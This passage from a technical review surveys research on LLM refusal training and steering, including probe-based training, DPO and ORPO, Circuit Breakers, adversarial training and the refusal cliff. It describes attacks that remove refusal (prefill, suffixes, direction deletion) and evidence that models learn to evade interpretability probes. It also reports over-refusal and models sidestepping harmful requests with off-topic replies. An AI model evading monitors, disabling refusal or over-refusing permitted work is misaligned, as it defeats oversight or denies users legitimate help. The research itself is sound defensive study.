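| One linear probe, updated | 0.06 / 0.22 | 0.01 / 0.13 | 0.03 / 0.14 |
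| One linear probe, retrained | 0.09 / 0.10 | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.12 / 0.16 |
| 16 non-linear probes, frozen | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.38 / 0.37 | 0.60 / 0.64 |
| 16 non-linear probes, updated | 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.01 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 0.07 |
| 16 non-linear probes, retrained | 0.05 / 0.22 | 0.10 / 0.07 | 0.12 / 0.27 |

Refitting makes a large difference in every column. The choice of detector matters much less, and the evidence for its effect is shaky. Training with 16 updated probes gives the lowest scores on plain requests, but scores vary between evaluations of the same model. The Llama model trained this way scored 0.05, 0.13 and 0.09 in three evaluations, and the one trained with a single updated probe scored 0.22 and 0.35 in two. Across whole training runs, the trade-offs between harmfulness and utility overlapped for all four detectors, and in Mistral they also overlapped for versions with 1 to 64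 probes.

The prefill results are the most impressive. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its refusal training intact, scores 0.09 on plain requests. When an attacker writes the start of the reply, it scores 0.59, while the version trained with 16 updated probes scores 0.07. This is plausibly because the probe scores every token of the harmful replies the model writes during training, so the loss acts in the middle of a reply as well as at its opening.

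The suffix test is much weaker evidence, because the suffixes made both untrained models less harmful than they were on plain requests. The odd text probably disrupts requests that the models would have answered anyway. The researchers also didn't adapt either attack to their training method, and they cite earlier work in which attacks designed against defences of this kind succeeded.

The researchers compared probe training on Mistral with DPO and two methods that steer the model while it runs, giving each method the same sets of 500 to 5,000 pairs of harmful and harmless replies. At the same level of utility, probe training made the model less harmful than DPO did with the smaller sets, and about equally harmful with 5,000 pairs. It beat both steering methods at every size. But only the amount of labelled data was equal, since probe training also generates hundreds of fresh replies to other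 prompts, while DPO learns from the fixed pairs. On Llama, DPO did no better with 5,000 pairs than with 750, so it may have been a poor fit for that model.

Utility held up fairly well, partly because the researchers picked from each run the least harmful checkpoint that kept at least 95% of the starting model's average score on general knowledge, school maths and instruction following. With 16 updated probes, Mistral's scores fell from 0.56 to 0.53 on knowledge, from 0.39 to 0.37 on maths and from 0.45 to 0.44 on instruction following. Llama's score rose from 0.50 to 0.56 on maths and fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on instruction following. The maths and instruction tests had only 100 items each, so changes of a few points could be due to chance.

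### Replies that sidestep the request

When the researchers asked the abliterated Llama for a tutorial on making a bomb, it complied. After probe training, the model said that a "bomb" in cooking is an especially tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

The researchers used a language model to sort replies to harmful requests into types. With updated probes, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of replies at the chosen checkpoints. Some of the other safe replies answered a harmless version of the request, such as how to reduce taxes legally. Others looked like compliance but contained only placeholders, and some were off topic. A large share, particularly in Mistral, was disrupted text such as endless numbering or repeated sentences. The KL anchor does not prevent this because it covers only harmless prompts.

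These replies score low on harmfulness, but they are not good replies. Asked for a guide to manipulating someone into suicide, the trained Llama model opened one reply with "What a wonderful topic!" and then gave muddled advice about supporting a suicidal person. Even the fajita recipe leaves the user unsure whether the model declined the request or misunderstood it.

Whether this repairs the link between recognising harm and refusing depends first on what counts as refusal. The method fails if refusal means declining, since the models almost never decline. It might qualify if refusal includes any reply that withholds harmful content, but only if the model withholds the content because it recognises the harm. When the model replies with the fajita recipe, it might still recognise the request as harmful and avoid it, or training might have made it mistake the request for one about cooking.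 In the second case, training would have weakened recognition, which worked before fine-tuning.

The ETH and Tübingen researchers offer one piece of evidence on whether recognition survives the training. They fitted a fresh probe to the trained Llama model and scored a similar recipe token by token. The reply scored as harmless on average, but the word "bomb" received the highest scores. They take this as a sign that the harmful concept remains detectable. The high scores could equally reflect the word itself, which presumably appears far more often in harmful replies than in harmless ones. A harm reading at the last instruction token, before the model has written anything, would be more informative. If it stayed as high as in the starting model, recognition would have survived. A causal test could then add the harm direction to a harmless request and check whether the model starts to sidestep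 the request.

Probe training seems to suppress harmful content by some means other than refusal. Deleting a refusal direction from the trained models hardly changes their harmfulness scores, as one would expect if refusal plays little part in their safety. The new behaviour also seems easy to undo. When the researchers took the Llama model trained with 16 updated probes and fine-tuned it on 400 harmless conversations, its harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama stayed at about 0.12. They suggest, but have not tested, that probe training makes only a small update to a model that still has an underlying tendency to comply, and that further training overrides this update.

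This behaviour also makes the usual measures misleading. Training removed most of the models' harmful replies, yet the models explicitly refuse at most 1% of harmful requests and up to 6% of the harmless ones in XSTest, so their harm gap is about zero or even negative. The low refusal rate on XSTest is also weak evidence of usefulness. The test sorts replies into compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, and none of these categories naturally fits an answer to a different question. A model that sidesteps harmful requests might also sidestep an innocent question that contains an alarming word, and a count of refusals would miss that.

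Other refusal research has also found safe replies that are not refusals. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compares a list of refusal phrases with Llama Guard's verdicts on 91,090 replies to harmful requests. The two disagreed on 9,653 replies, 8,917 of which Llama Guard rated safe although they matched no refusal phrase. A tester of a probe-trained model needs to measure at least how often it gives harmful help, how often it openly declines, and how often it properly answers harmless requests.

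The lack of refusals may be due more to the starting models than to the method. The hinge loss penalises harmful replies without specifying a better one, and neither model had working refusal behaviour to begin with. In a parallel experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3 14B against probes for dishonesty. Its score on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75 depending on the detector, and its replies stayed coherent. Qwen3 could already answer honestly when nobody pressed it to lie, so training had honest behaviour to build on. A model with its refusal training intact might likewise respond to a harm probe by refusing more. Another obvious step is to add example refusals to the loss, as HARC does, but the paper tries neither this nor a model with intact refusal training.

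### The dispute over training on internal signals

Many people in AI safety think that nobody should train a model against a probe. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's classic 2022 warning that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls such training "the most forbidden technique".

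The underlying idea is to use interpretability as a test set. Developers who train only on a model's outputs can still check its internals to see whether the good behaviour is genuine. But if they also train on the internals and the warning signs vanish, they cannot tell whether the problem is gone or just hidden.

Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, defends this research but does not endorse using internals to train the most advanced models. He argues that all training optimises some proxy for what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but not on internals. He adds that some goals, such as having the model act for the right reasons, may be easier to specify using internals. Goodfire's *Intentional design* argues more broadly that training without internals is an expensive process of guessing and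 checking, though Goodfire's business is applying interpretability.

Nanda worried more about probes that developers refit during training than about frozen ones. He thought that after training against a frozen probe, developers could probably fit a new one that works. Regularly refitting the probe would make the training more effective, but it would also select for models whose representations no probe can easily read, and if continued long enough it would make probing useless.

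The ETH and Tübingen results support Nanda on frozen probes and on refitting being more effective. They do not support the prediction that refitting ruins probing, at least over 50 rounds. At the best layer in each model, fresh linear probes on the models trained with updated probes reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, almost the same as on the starting models. On data unrelated to the training, they reached 0.93 to 0.99 at the best layer, compared with 0.95 and 0.98 before. When the researchers retrained the probe from scratch every round, some later layers became harder to probe, a small-scale version of the damage Nanda feared.

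A probe fitted before the training would probably work less well afterwards than a freshly fitted one. The refitted probes rotated by up to about 90° from their starting direction. That may overstate how far the harm signal moved, because many directions can separate the same two groups. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained several probes on different samples from one model, and those probes also had low cosine similarities with each other. Still, anyone using an old probe on a newly trained model should refit it first.

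Keeping a model's internals out of training doesn't guarantee that they stay readable. Wehner and Fritz had Gemma 3 1B write several replies to each toxic comment, then used DPO to favour the least toxic one, as scored by a probe in one version and an ordinary text classifier in the other. Toxicity fell from 23% of replies to 14% with the probe and 11% with the classifier. Newly trained probes then detected toxicity with an AUC of 0.926 in the probe-trained model but only 0.770 in the classifier-trained one, even though its training never used the activations directly. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing replies by probe score rewards the model for keeping the features that the probe reads. They ran each method only once and call the results noisy. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* similarly reports that training only on a model's outputs can make its written reasoning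 look safe as well.

There is also evidence that models learn to evade probes. Wehner and Fritz cite work by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned during reinforcement learning to evade standard linear probes, though not some other designs. They also cite work by Cundy and Gleave in which training with lie detectors produced either honesty or evasion, depending on the set-up. In reinforcement learning, unlike the method here, the model gets only a reward and no gradient through the probe. Nanda thought that reinforcement learning sounded less risky for this reason. A commenter on his post guessed the opposite, arguing that a model trained with the gradient learns to beat one particular probe, while a model trained with a reward learns evasion that carries over to others.

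The LessWrong post *Training on Interpretability Probes Is Bad in Proportion to…* offers a more useful way to think about these conflicting results. It argues that the danger depends on how easily the model can disguise a feature without impairing its thinking, and on how strongly the rest of training favours that feature. By the second measure, the ETH and Tübingen experiments were an easy case, because nothing in the loss rewarded harmful or dishonest replies. The frozen probes show that the model can still evade detection in such a case if changing its activations is easier than changing its text.

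In a harder case, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned Gemma on toxic comments and added a penalty from a frozen probe. Toxicity rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it, so the penalty did little to counter training data that rewarded toxic writing. Nobody has shown that refitting the probe would do better in this case. The same question arises when deception earns a model more reward, which is the case that most concerns critics of the technique.

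Even for harmful content, the main check of whether a probe can still detect harm is limited, because its harmful examples were BeaverTails replies, which the trained model read but did not write. The probe refits during training also used such replies, so they could not correct for a model that represents its own harmful text differently. An operator needs a probe that catches harmful text the trained model writes. One could test for this by collecting the harmful replies that still get through under attack and checking whether a newly fitted probe flags them.

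## Training that strengthens refusal without reading the harm signal

Most safety training never measures a model's harm signal. Developers train the model on written refusals, shift its activations on harmful text away from their usual values, or interfere with its refusal direction while training it to refuse anyway. Such training could still repair the link between recognising harm and refusing, because it rewards refusal only on harmful requests and a model that already has a harm signal may learn to use it. But the model may instead learn to refuse certain topics, phrases or formats. Developers can distinguish these outcomes only with a test that changes the harm signal.

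### Refusal fine-tuning and preference training

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each word of a written refusal. DPO also lowers the probability of a worse reply. For a request $x$ with a preferred reply $y^+$, such as a refusal, and a rejected reply $y^-$, such as a harmful answer, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

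Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ comes from a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is often about 0.1. The loss starts at 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls to 0.59 if training makes the refusal four times as likely as in the frozen copy and the harmful answer half as likely. The loss contains no activations, so any internal change that produces these probabilities gives the same loss.

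Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three kinds of output training on base models: ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with written reasoning about why each request was safe or harmful, and ORPO, a method related to DPO that needs no frozen copy of the model. Each cell gives the attack success rate on 2,000 adversarial requests from WildJailbreak, then the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model refused.

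| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on Llama cut successful attacks by only about 8 percentage points and raised refusals of harmless questions by about 54 points, as one would expect if the model had mainly learned to refuse alarming words. ORPO did better on both measures in all three models. Its loss function may not explain all of the improvement, because the training data also differed. ORPO used 11,179 pairs from BeaverTails, while the other methods used 4,000 BeaverTails prompts and 16,000 harmless ones.

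The training method also changed where the models computed refusal. When Nguyen and colleagues swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts in Llama, the component with the largest effect after ordinary fine-tuning was a late attention head that suppressed refusal. After fine-tuning with reasoning, it was the MLP in the final layer, and after ORPO the effect was spread over several MLPs. But harmful and harmless prompts differ in more than harm, so these swaps can't show whether refusal depends on the harm signal.

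Output training can evidently build some of the link between the harm signal and refusal, since post-training increased harm-selective refusal writing in all 18 model pairs that Weng and colleagues studied. But it may build the link only for requests that look like the training data. A developer who claims a broader repair should show that the increase also appears on matched harmful and harmless requests disguised in ways that were absent from training.

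The wording of refusals in the training data affects how easily someone can later remove refusal from the model. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traced the refusal direction in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model largely to the training loss on the first word of each refusal. If most refusals open the same way, training concentrates its changes in a few directions, and deleting those directions disables refusal. More varied openings spread the changes out and can make refusal harder to delete. Varying the openings is an easy precaution for open models, but it doesn't affect whether refusal depends on harm.

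### Circuit Breakers and RepBend

Circuit Breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in 2024, change the activations that harmful text produces. With $h_{\text{old}}$ as the original model's activation and $h_{\text{new}}$ as the trained model's, the losses on harmful and harmless text are

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0, \cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})\big), \qquad L_{\text{harmless}} = \lVert h_{\text{old}} - h_{\text{new}} \rVert$$

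If harmful text originally produced the activation (3, 4), moving it to (4, −3) brings the harmful loss to zero, because the two are at a right angle. This is meant to stop the model from continuing with harmful text, but the loss doesn't specify what it should write instead, so the result may be a broken reply rather than a refusal. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) describes a method, RepBend, that moves activations away from unsafe representations and also towards safe ones.

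Recent comparisons of Circuit Breakers give conflicting results. In *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues found that Circuit Breakers cut the average harm score over six attacks on Llama 3 8B from 14.9 to 3.9 out of 100 and raised refusals of harmless but borderline questions from 7.4% to 49.0%. On Mistral 7B, these refusals rose from 1.7% to 83.3%. Chua and colleagues, however, measured almost no rise in over-refusal on Llama 3.1 8B. Chen and colleagues also found a large improvement against adversarial suffixes, whereas *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) reports that Circuit Breakers reduced Llama 3's safe replies to these attacks from 84% to 65%.

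All three groups tested Circuit Breakers as a rival to their own method, using different settings and test requests. The 65% deserves the least weight because *From Detection to Refusal* describes Circuit Breakers as a different method, one that maps inputs to a predefined refusal direction. The disagreement over harmless requests is harder to dismiss, so anyone considering Circuit Breakers should measure over-refusal on their own model.

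Circuit Breakers are unlikely to repair the link between recognising harm and refusing, and they could damage recognition, since their loss trains the model to represent harmful text differently from before. A tester should check recognition with a newly fitted probe and count explicit refusals separately from incoherent output. RepBend has a better chance of repairing the link if its safe representations come from refusals, but a model could learn to produce those representations without using the harm signal.

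### Training refusal to survive interference

Because deleting one direction can disable refusal, several methods disable that direction during training and still require the model to refuse. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) is an early example. Its measurements also showed that deletion can produce readings outside the model's normal range. For example, if readings along the refusal direction average 8 for harmful requests and 3 for harmless ones, deletion sets the reading to 0, which neither group normally produces, so the model may behave oddly or keep refusing. Setting it to 3 better imitates an attack that makes a harmful request look harmless. The harmless readings were far from zero in Llama 3 8B but close to it in Gemma 2B.

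The refusal rate on MMLU after this training was at most 0.1%. That is weak evidence against over-refusal, because few exam questions resemble harmful requests.

Two later methods vary how training interferes with refusal. *Beyond Surface Alignment* removes the refusal direction at random during training. On Llama 3 8B, removing it too rarely left the model vulnerable, and removing it too often made the model refuse harmless requests. A single fixed direction gave a better balance than separate directions for each layer or directions recomputed during training. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* disables every refusal direction found so far in each round of training and trains the model to refuse without them, so that an attacker would have to suppress several mechanisms at once. Its training data includes compliant answers to XSTest questions, so its over-refusal needs testing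 on a different benchmark.

Latent adversarial training doesn't fix the direction of interference in advance. For each harmful request, it searches for a small change $\delta$ to the activations that makes refusal least likely, and then trains the weights $\theta$ to refuse in spite of it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\; -\log p_\theta\big(\text{refusal} \mid x,\, h+\delta\big)$$

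Here $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) checks the result by extracting refusal directions from models with and without this training and deleting each direction from both models. Both tests matter because a model may still refuse after the old direction is deleted, yet have a new one that is easy to delete.

These methods could plausibly make refusal depend on the harm signal incidentally. With the usual refusal direction disabled, the model has to learn to refuse harmful requests on some other basis, and its harm signal is an obvious candidate. However, the refusal direction may carry some harm information, in which case disabling it would train the model to refuse without part of its harm signal. A useful test would be to repeat the training with the harm component removed from the refusal direction before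 that direction is disabled, then compare how strongly refusal responds to harm in the two models.

### Adversarial training on simulated attacks

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues published a related method that trains a small steering network and leaves the model's weights unchanged. To defend against unfamiliar attacks without collecting attack prompts, they simulated the activations that successful attacks produce.

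Training alternates between two steps.

1. Take the activations $h$ of plain harmful requests that the model refuses. Search for 512 directions $v$ that have large, consistent effects on a later layer when added to them, and favour directions that the current steering network corrects poorly. The simulated attack is $h + Rv$, where $R$ sets the size of the change.

2. Train a network $f$ that gives every activation a single score, with high scores for refused requests. Its slope $\nabla f$ should be close to zero for harmless requests and steep for simulated attacks:

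$$L = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{other}} f(h) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{refused}} f(h) + 100 \operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmless}} \lVert\nabla f(h)\rVert^2 - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{simulated}} \lVert\nabla f(h)\rVert^2$$

"Other" covers harmless requests and simulated attacks, and a further term penalises slopes greater than 1. While the model runs, the defence moves the activation uphill 20 times, with step size $\eta$:

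$$h \leftarrow h + \eta \nabla f(h)$$

The method should barely shift a harmless request but move an attack towards refusal. The simulation at least reproduces the effect of an attack. In an initial test on Llama 3 8B, an average of 148 out of 512 directions made the model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse.

Chen and colleagues tested the defence on three models, using 1,000 harmful training prompts, 500 ordinary ones and 500 borderline harmless ones. Each cell below gives the average harm score (out of 100) over six attacks, followed by the share of borderline harmless questions the model refused.

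| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.9 / 7.4% | 59.7 / 1.7% | 33.3 / 4.6% |
| Circuit Breakers | 3.9 / 49.0% | 5.4 / 83.3% | 5.7 / 35.5% |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.1 / 38.4% | 6.7 / 32.3% | 5.8 / 28.3% |
| Simulated attacks | 4.0 / 16.6% | 5.3 / 20.7% | 4.5 / 23.3% |

The new method protects about as well as Circuit Breakers, and the models refuse fewer harmless questions. Over-refusal still more than doubled on Llama and rose about twelvefold on Mistral. The comparison probably also overstates the new method's advantage, because its 500 borderline training questions came from OR-Bench, the benchmark also used for the test. Accuracy on school maths fell by 4 points on Qwen and by about 1 point or less on the other two models.

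The defence was also fairly effective against an attacker who knew about it. On Mistral, optimising suffixes against the steered model raised the harm score from 7.1 to 12.6, and giving the attacker access to the steering network raised it to 15.5. The undefended model scored 63.3 against ordinary suffixes. Chen and colleagues warn that encoded requests may produce activations their simulation can't reproduce, because it only adds directions to activations from plain requests.

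Although the method has no harm probe, its steering network may still learn to use the harm signal. The simulated attacks start from activations of harmful requests and add a direction that turns off refusal without necessarily removing the harm signal. A network that steers these activations but leaves harmless ones alone could be using that signal, or it could be detecting the added direction, which the harmless training activations don't contain. Adding the same directions to harmless activations would distinguish these cases, because a network that uses the harm signal should still leave them alone. Even if the network passed this test, the repair would be in the steering network and not in the model.

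### Activation consistency training

A model that refuses a plain harmful request but answers a reworded version can be trained to treat the two alike. Irpan and colleagues introduced two methods for this in 2025, working mainly with Gemma models. The output method trains the model to answer the reworded request as it answers the plain one. Activation consistency training instead trains the model so that its activations on the two requests match.

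In May 2026, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, applied both methods to five open reasoning models. Training on outputs is expensive for such models because every example can include thousands of words of reasoning. Activation consistency training needs only the prompts. It compares the activations at the tokens that end both prompts, typically about six template tokens just before the reasoning begins:

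$$L_{\text{match}} = \sum_{l}\sum_{t} \big\lVert h_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{reworded}})_{l,t} - h_{\text{old}}(x_{\text{plain}})_{l,t} \big\rVert^2$$

The sums run over all layers $l$ and the shared tokens $t$. The target activations come from the original model and stay fixed. If the plain request gives activations (5, 6) at one position and the reworded one gives (2, 3), the loss there is $(5-2)^2 + (6-3)^2 = 18$. A similar loss on harmless requests keeps their activations where they were. Each model was trained with LoRA on about 100 pairs of plain and reworded harmful requests and 100 ordinary harmless ones.

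Shah and colleagues tested the models on 98 new harmful requests in fixed rewordings. They also trained a separate attacking model against each defended model with reinforcement learning, and gave it 40 attempts per request. Each cell lists the results for the original model, activation training and output training, in that order.

| Model | Fixed attacks succeeding (%) | Trained attacker succeeding (%) | MMLU (%) |
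|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2 / 4.5 / 0.0 | 94 / 1 / 1 | 83.1 / 75.2 / 80.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6 / 0.0 / 18.4 | 100 / 0 / 30 | 80.3 / 75.0 / 79.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 63.2 / 2.4 / 51.0 | 100 / 14 / 36 | 60.9 / 57.4 / 58.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 73.5 / 11.2 / 14.3 | 88 / 33 / 57 | 69.6 / 66.9 / 69.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 / 1.0 / 0.0 | 97 / 0 / 15 | 75.9 / 70.1 / 73.5 |

Activation training was much more effective than output training on the Qwen models, and it resisted the trained attacker at least as well on all five models. The near-zero scores may overstate this resistance, because the attacker started from examples of the same automated rewording method that supplied the defence's training data and had few successes to learn from.

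The training lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 2.7 to 7.9 points, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 for output training. More seriously, Shah and colleagues report no over-refusal benchmark for the trained models. All the reworded training prompts were harmful, so a model could reduce its loss by learning to refuse anything in that style. Adding pairs of plain and reworded harmless requests to the training data would remove this shortcut, and similar pairs would test for it.

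Activation training seems to establish refusal before the model starts reasoning. Shah and colleagues replaced each trained model's reasoning with reasoning from the original model that favoured answering. All five activation-trained models still refused at least 98% of the attacks, while most of the output-trained models complied. The activation-trained Qwen3 8B still refused even when the researchers also supplied the first sentence of a harmful answer.

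To find out what the training had changed, they subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's at the shared tokens and averaged the difference at each layer to get a direction. If the defence works through this direction, adding it to the original model's activations should produce refusals, and subtracting it from the trained model's should remove them.

| Model and strength | Attacks refused, original plus direction | Attacks refused, trained minus direction | Harmless requests refused, original plus direction |
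|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, 5 | 61.2% | 58.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, 10 | 100.0% | 1.2% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, 20 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 56.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning, 10 | 72.4% | 5.1% | 35.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, 10 | 33.7% | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, 400 | 53.2% | Unusable | Unusable |

Both predictions held clearly in the two Qwen models. In Gemma, adding the direction raised refusals from about 7%, but subtracting it removed almost none. Phi-4-reasoning gave many empty replies under steering, and GPT-OSS produced unusable output in two of the three conditions. The first column is also hard to interpret for those two models, because 70% and 88% of the fixed attacks, respectively, had already failed on the original versions, and Shah and colleagues don't report either model's refusal rate without steering.

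The result most relevant to the link between harm and refusal is that, at strength 5, the same added vector made Qwen3 8B refuse 61% of attacks and none of the harmless requests. Something already in the activations must have determined the vector's effect. It could be the harm signal or the style of the attacks, since the harmless requests were plain.

Activation consistency training could repair the link between recognising a reworded request as harmful and refusing it. But the model can also lower the loss without repairing that link, because the target activations at the template tokens contain the refusal signal and the model can learn to reproduce it directly. A good test would weaken the harm signal in the user's text and check whether the trained model refuses fewer attacks. The method also works only if the original model refuses the plain request. If the original model answers it,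 training teaches the model to answer the reworded request too.

### The refusal cliff in reasoning models

In some reasoning models, refusal seems to fail after the reasoning, just before the answer. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it throughout the reasoning. When poorly defended models received harmful requests, the probe's refusal score rose to a plateau, then dropped sharply at the few template tokens that close the reasoning. They call this drop the refusal cliff. Better-defended models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, had little or no drop.

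Part of the cause appears to be a small set of attention heads that push against refusal at those tokens. Disabling 3% of the heads reduced attack success below 10%. Because disabling heads can also damage other abilities, Yin and colleagues preferred to fine-tune, and they used the drop to choose the training examples:

$$\text{drop} = \text{plateau refusal score} - \text{final refusal score}$$

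A request that drops from 0.9 to 0.2 makes a good training example, while one that drops from 0.9 to 0.85 leaves little to repair. The training set consists of the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000 in WildJailbreak. The table gives attack success rates and general knowledge scores for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Training examples | JailbreakBench | WildJailbreak | MMLU-Pro |
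|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% / 31.2% | 19.0% / 38.0% | 42.7% / 45.4% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% / 1.0% | 2.0% / 1.0% | 40.7% / 42.9% |
| 5,600 chosen by a safety classifier | 4.0% / 1.5% | 6.5% / 1.8% | 40.8% / 43.7% |
| 700 with the largest drops | 5.0% / 3.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% | 41.7% / 44.7% |

Training on the 700 examples achieved most of the improvement with less loss of general knowledge. However, Yin and colleagues didn't test 700 randomly chosen examples, which might have worked nearly as well because refusal fine-tuning often needs little data. They also didn't measure over-refusal.

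The probe is meant to detect refusal, not harm, so the plateau is not direct evidence that the model recognises harm. But the probe's training data pairs refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, so it can't fully separate the two. If the probe partly detects harm, the plateau may be a harm signal that never became a plan to refuse. That would fit Weng and colleagues' finding that Qwen reasoning models write refusal late. The drop at the end is better evidence of a failure to refuse, since disabling the attention heads responsible for it changed the models' behaviour.

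Fine-tuning on these examples could repair the link between recognising harm and refusing, if the model does recognise the harm, but a smaller drop afterwards would show only that refusal lasts until the answer. A more direct way to choose examples would be to take requests that the model answers despite a high harm reading at the last instruction token. Nobody has tested this rule. A test would need a harm probe trained on matched requests and a random set of examples of the same size for comparison.

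## Steering the model while it runs

Because steering leaves the weights alone, an operator can adjust its strength without retraining, or switch it off.

There are three main ways to steer a model towards refusing harmful requests. The operator can add a refusal direction to every request, add a harm direction to every request, or run a detector first and intervene only when it fires. One formula covers all three:

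$$h' = h + \alpha\, g(x)\, v$$

Here $v$ is the added direction and $\alpha$ is its strength. The gate $g(x)$ is always 1 in the first two designs. In the third, it is 1 if the detector fires on request $x$ and 0 otherwise.

The operator must also choose the layer, the token positions and the timing. Adding a harm direction near the output may do nothing, because too few layers remain to turn it into refusal. The vector can go into the user's text, the reply or both. A model runs once over the prompt and then once for each token it writes, so the operator can add the vector once or at every step. The strength needed depends on the size of the model's activations, which varies widely between models. One method discussed below used 0.25 in Mistral 7B and 550 in Gemma 3 4B.

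Adding a refusal direction bypasses the link between recognising harm and refusing, while adding a harm direction still depends on later layers to turn the extra harm signal into a refusal.

Adding the same amount of either vector to every request works much like lowering the threshold for refusal. It can separate harmful requests from harmless ones only if their activations already differ. Suppose a model refuses when a request's score reaches 5. Two disguised harmful requests score 3 and 4, two harmless ones in the same disguise score 1 and 2, and the model answers all four. Adding 2 to every score makes it refuse only the harmful pair, while adding 4 makes it refuse everything. If all four had scored 3, no addition could have separated them.

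### Adding refusal to every request

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested four steering methods on failures that particular models had shown. For each model, they collected 50 harmful requests that it had answered with usable help. A language model then wrote 19 harmful variants of each request, including paraphrases, misspellings and translations into French and Spanish. It also wrote 10 similar but harmless requests, half with the same structure as the original and half with the same alarming words. The harmful variants are much milder than disguises such as code, but the harmless requests make this a good test of precision.

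The simplest method, AST (activation steering), adds a refusal direction to the model's activations on every request, across the middle half of the layers. To find this direction, Canesse and colleagues compared activations on harmless requests, each followed once by a refusal phrase and once by a compliant phrase. The comparison includes no harmful requests, so it largely avoids the ambiguity in Arditi and colleagues' direction, which could represent either harm or refusal.

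Across four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, AST raised refusals of the harmful requests from 18–40% to 87–96%, but it also raised refusals of the harmless neighbours from at most 3% to 33–72%. In Gemma 3 4B, the harm gap fell slightly, from 17.0 to 15.5 points, although the model refused almost five times as many harmful requests as before. AST also lowered MMLU scores by 6 to 22 points.

### Adding the harm direction in Sarvam-30B

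Kompella and Mahajan tried the harm direction on harmful requests that Sarvam-30B had answered in Indian languages. They first added it once, at layer 10, and estimated the log-probability of a refusal word at each later layer. The table shows the change in log-probability from the unsteered model.

| Layer | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in log-probability | +1.70 | +1.62 | +0.62 | −1.31 |

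Steering at layer 10 makes the refusal word about 5.5 times as likely, but by the output layer the word is less likely than without steering. Adding the direction at several layers in the same pass did not carry the effect through to the output either.

The researchers then added the direction to the activation at the newest token at every step while the model wrote, with a strength of 4, about 27% of the length of a typical activation. This restored refusal in 65% of cases (95% confidence interval 50% to 78%). The model refused 4% of the harmless requests that it had previously answered (interval 1% to 13%). A random direction of the same length restored refusal in about 13% of cases, so perhaps a fifth of the effect is general disruption.

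The low rate of harmless refusals is encouraging because the harmless and harmful requests came from closely matched pairs. Both groups received the same vector, so the difference in refusals must come from something already in the activations, most likely the harm signal.

The effect of steering depended heavily on the layer. At the same strength, it restored 87% of refusals at layer 5, 93% at layer 8, 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. Kompella and Mahajan do not explain why layer 10 gives 80% here and 65% in the main test. They report how often the model refused harmless requests only for layer 10, so layer 8 is not necessarily a better choice. A refusal direction taken from the point where the model gives its verdict restored at most one refusal in five attempts, but five attempts are too few to rule it out.

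### Damping a late attention layer

Another option is to weaken the components that push against refusal. Kompella and Mahajan estimated how each component of Sarvam-30B affected refusal words. By their estimate, the experts in the last layer pushed towards refusal and the attention step in the same layer pushed against it. They tried scaling both and measured the side effects using perplexity on ordinary text, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next word.

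| Change in the last layer | Refusals restored | Perplexity, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Attention update halved | 54% | 1.09 |
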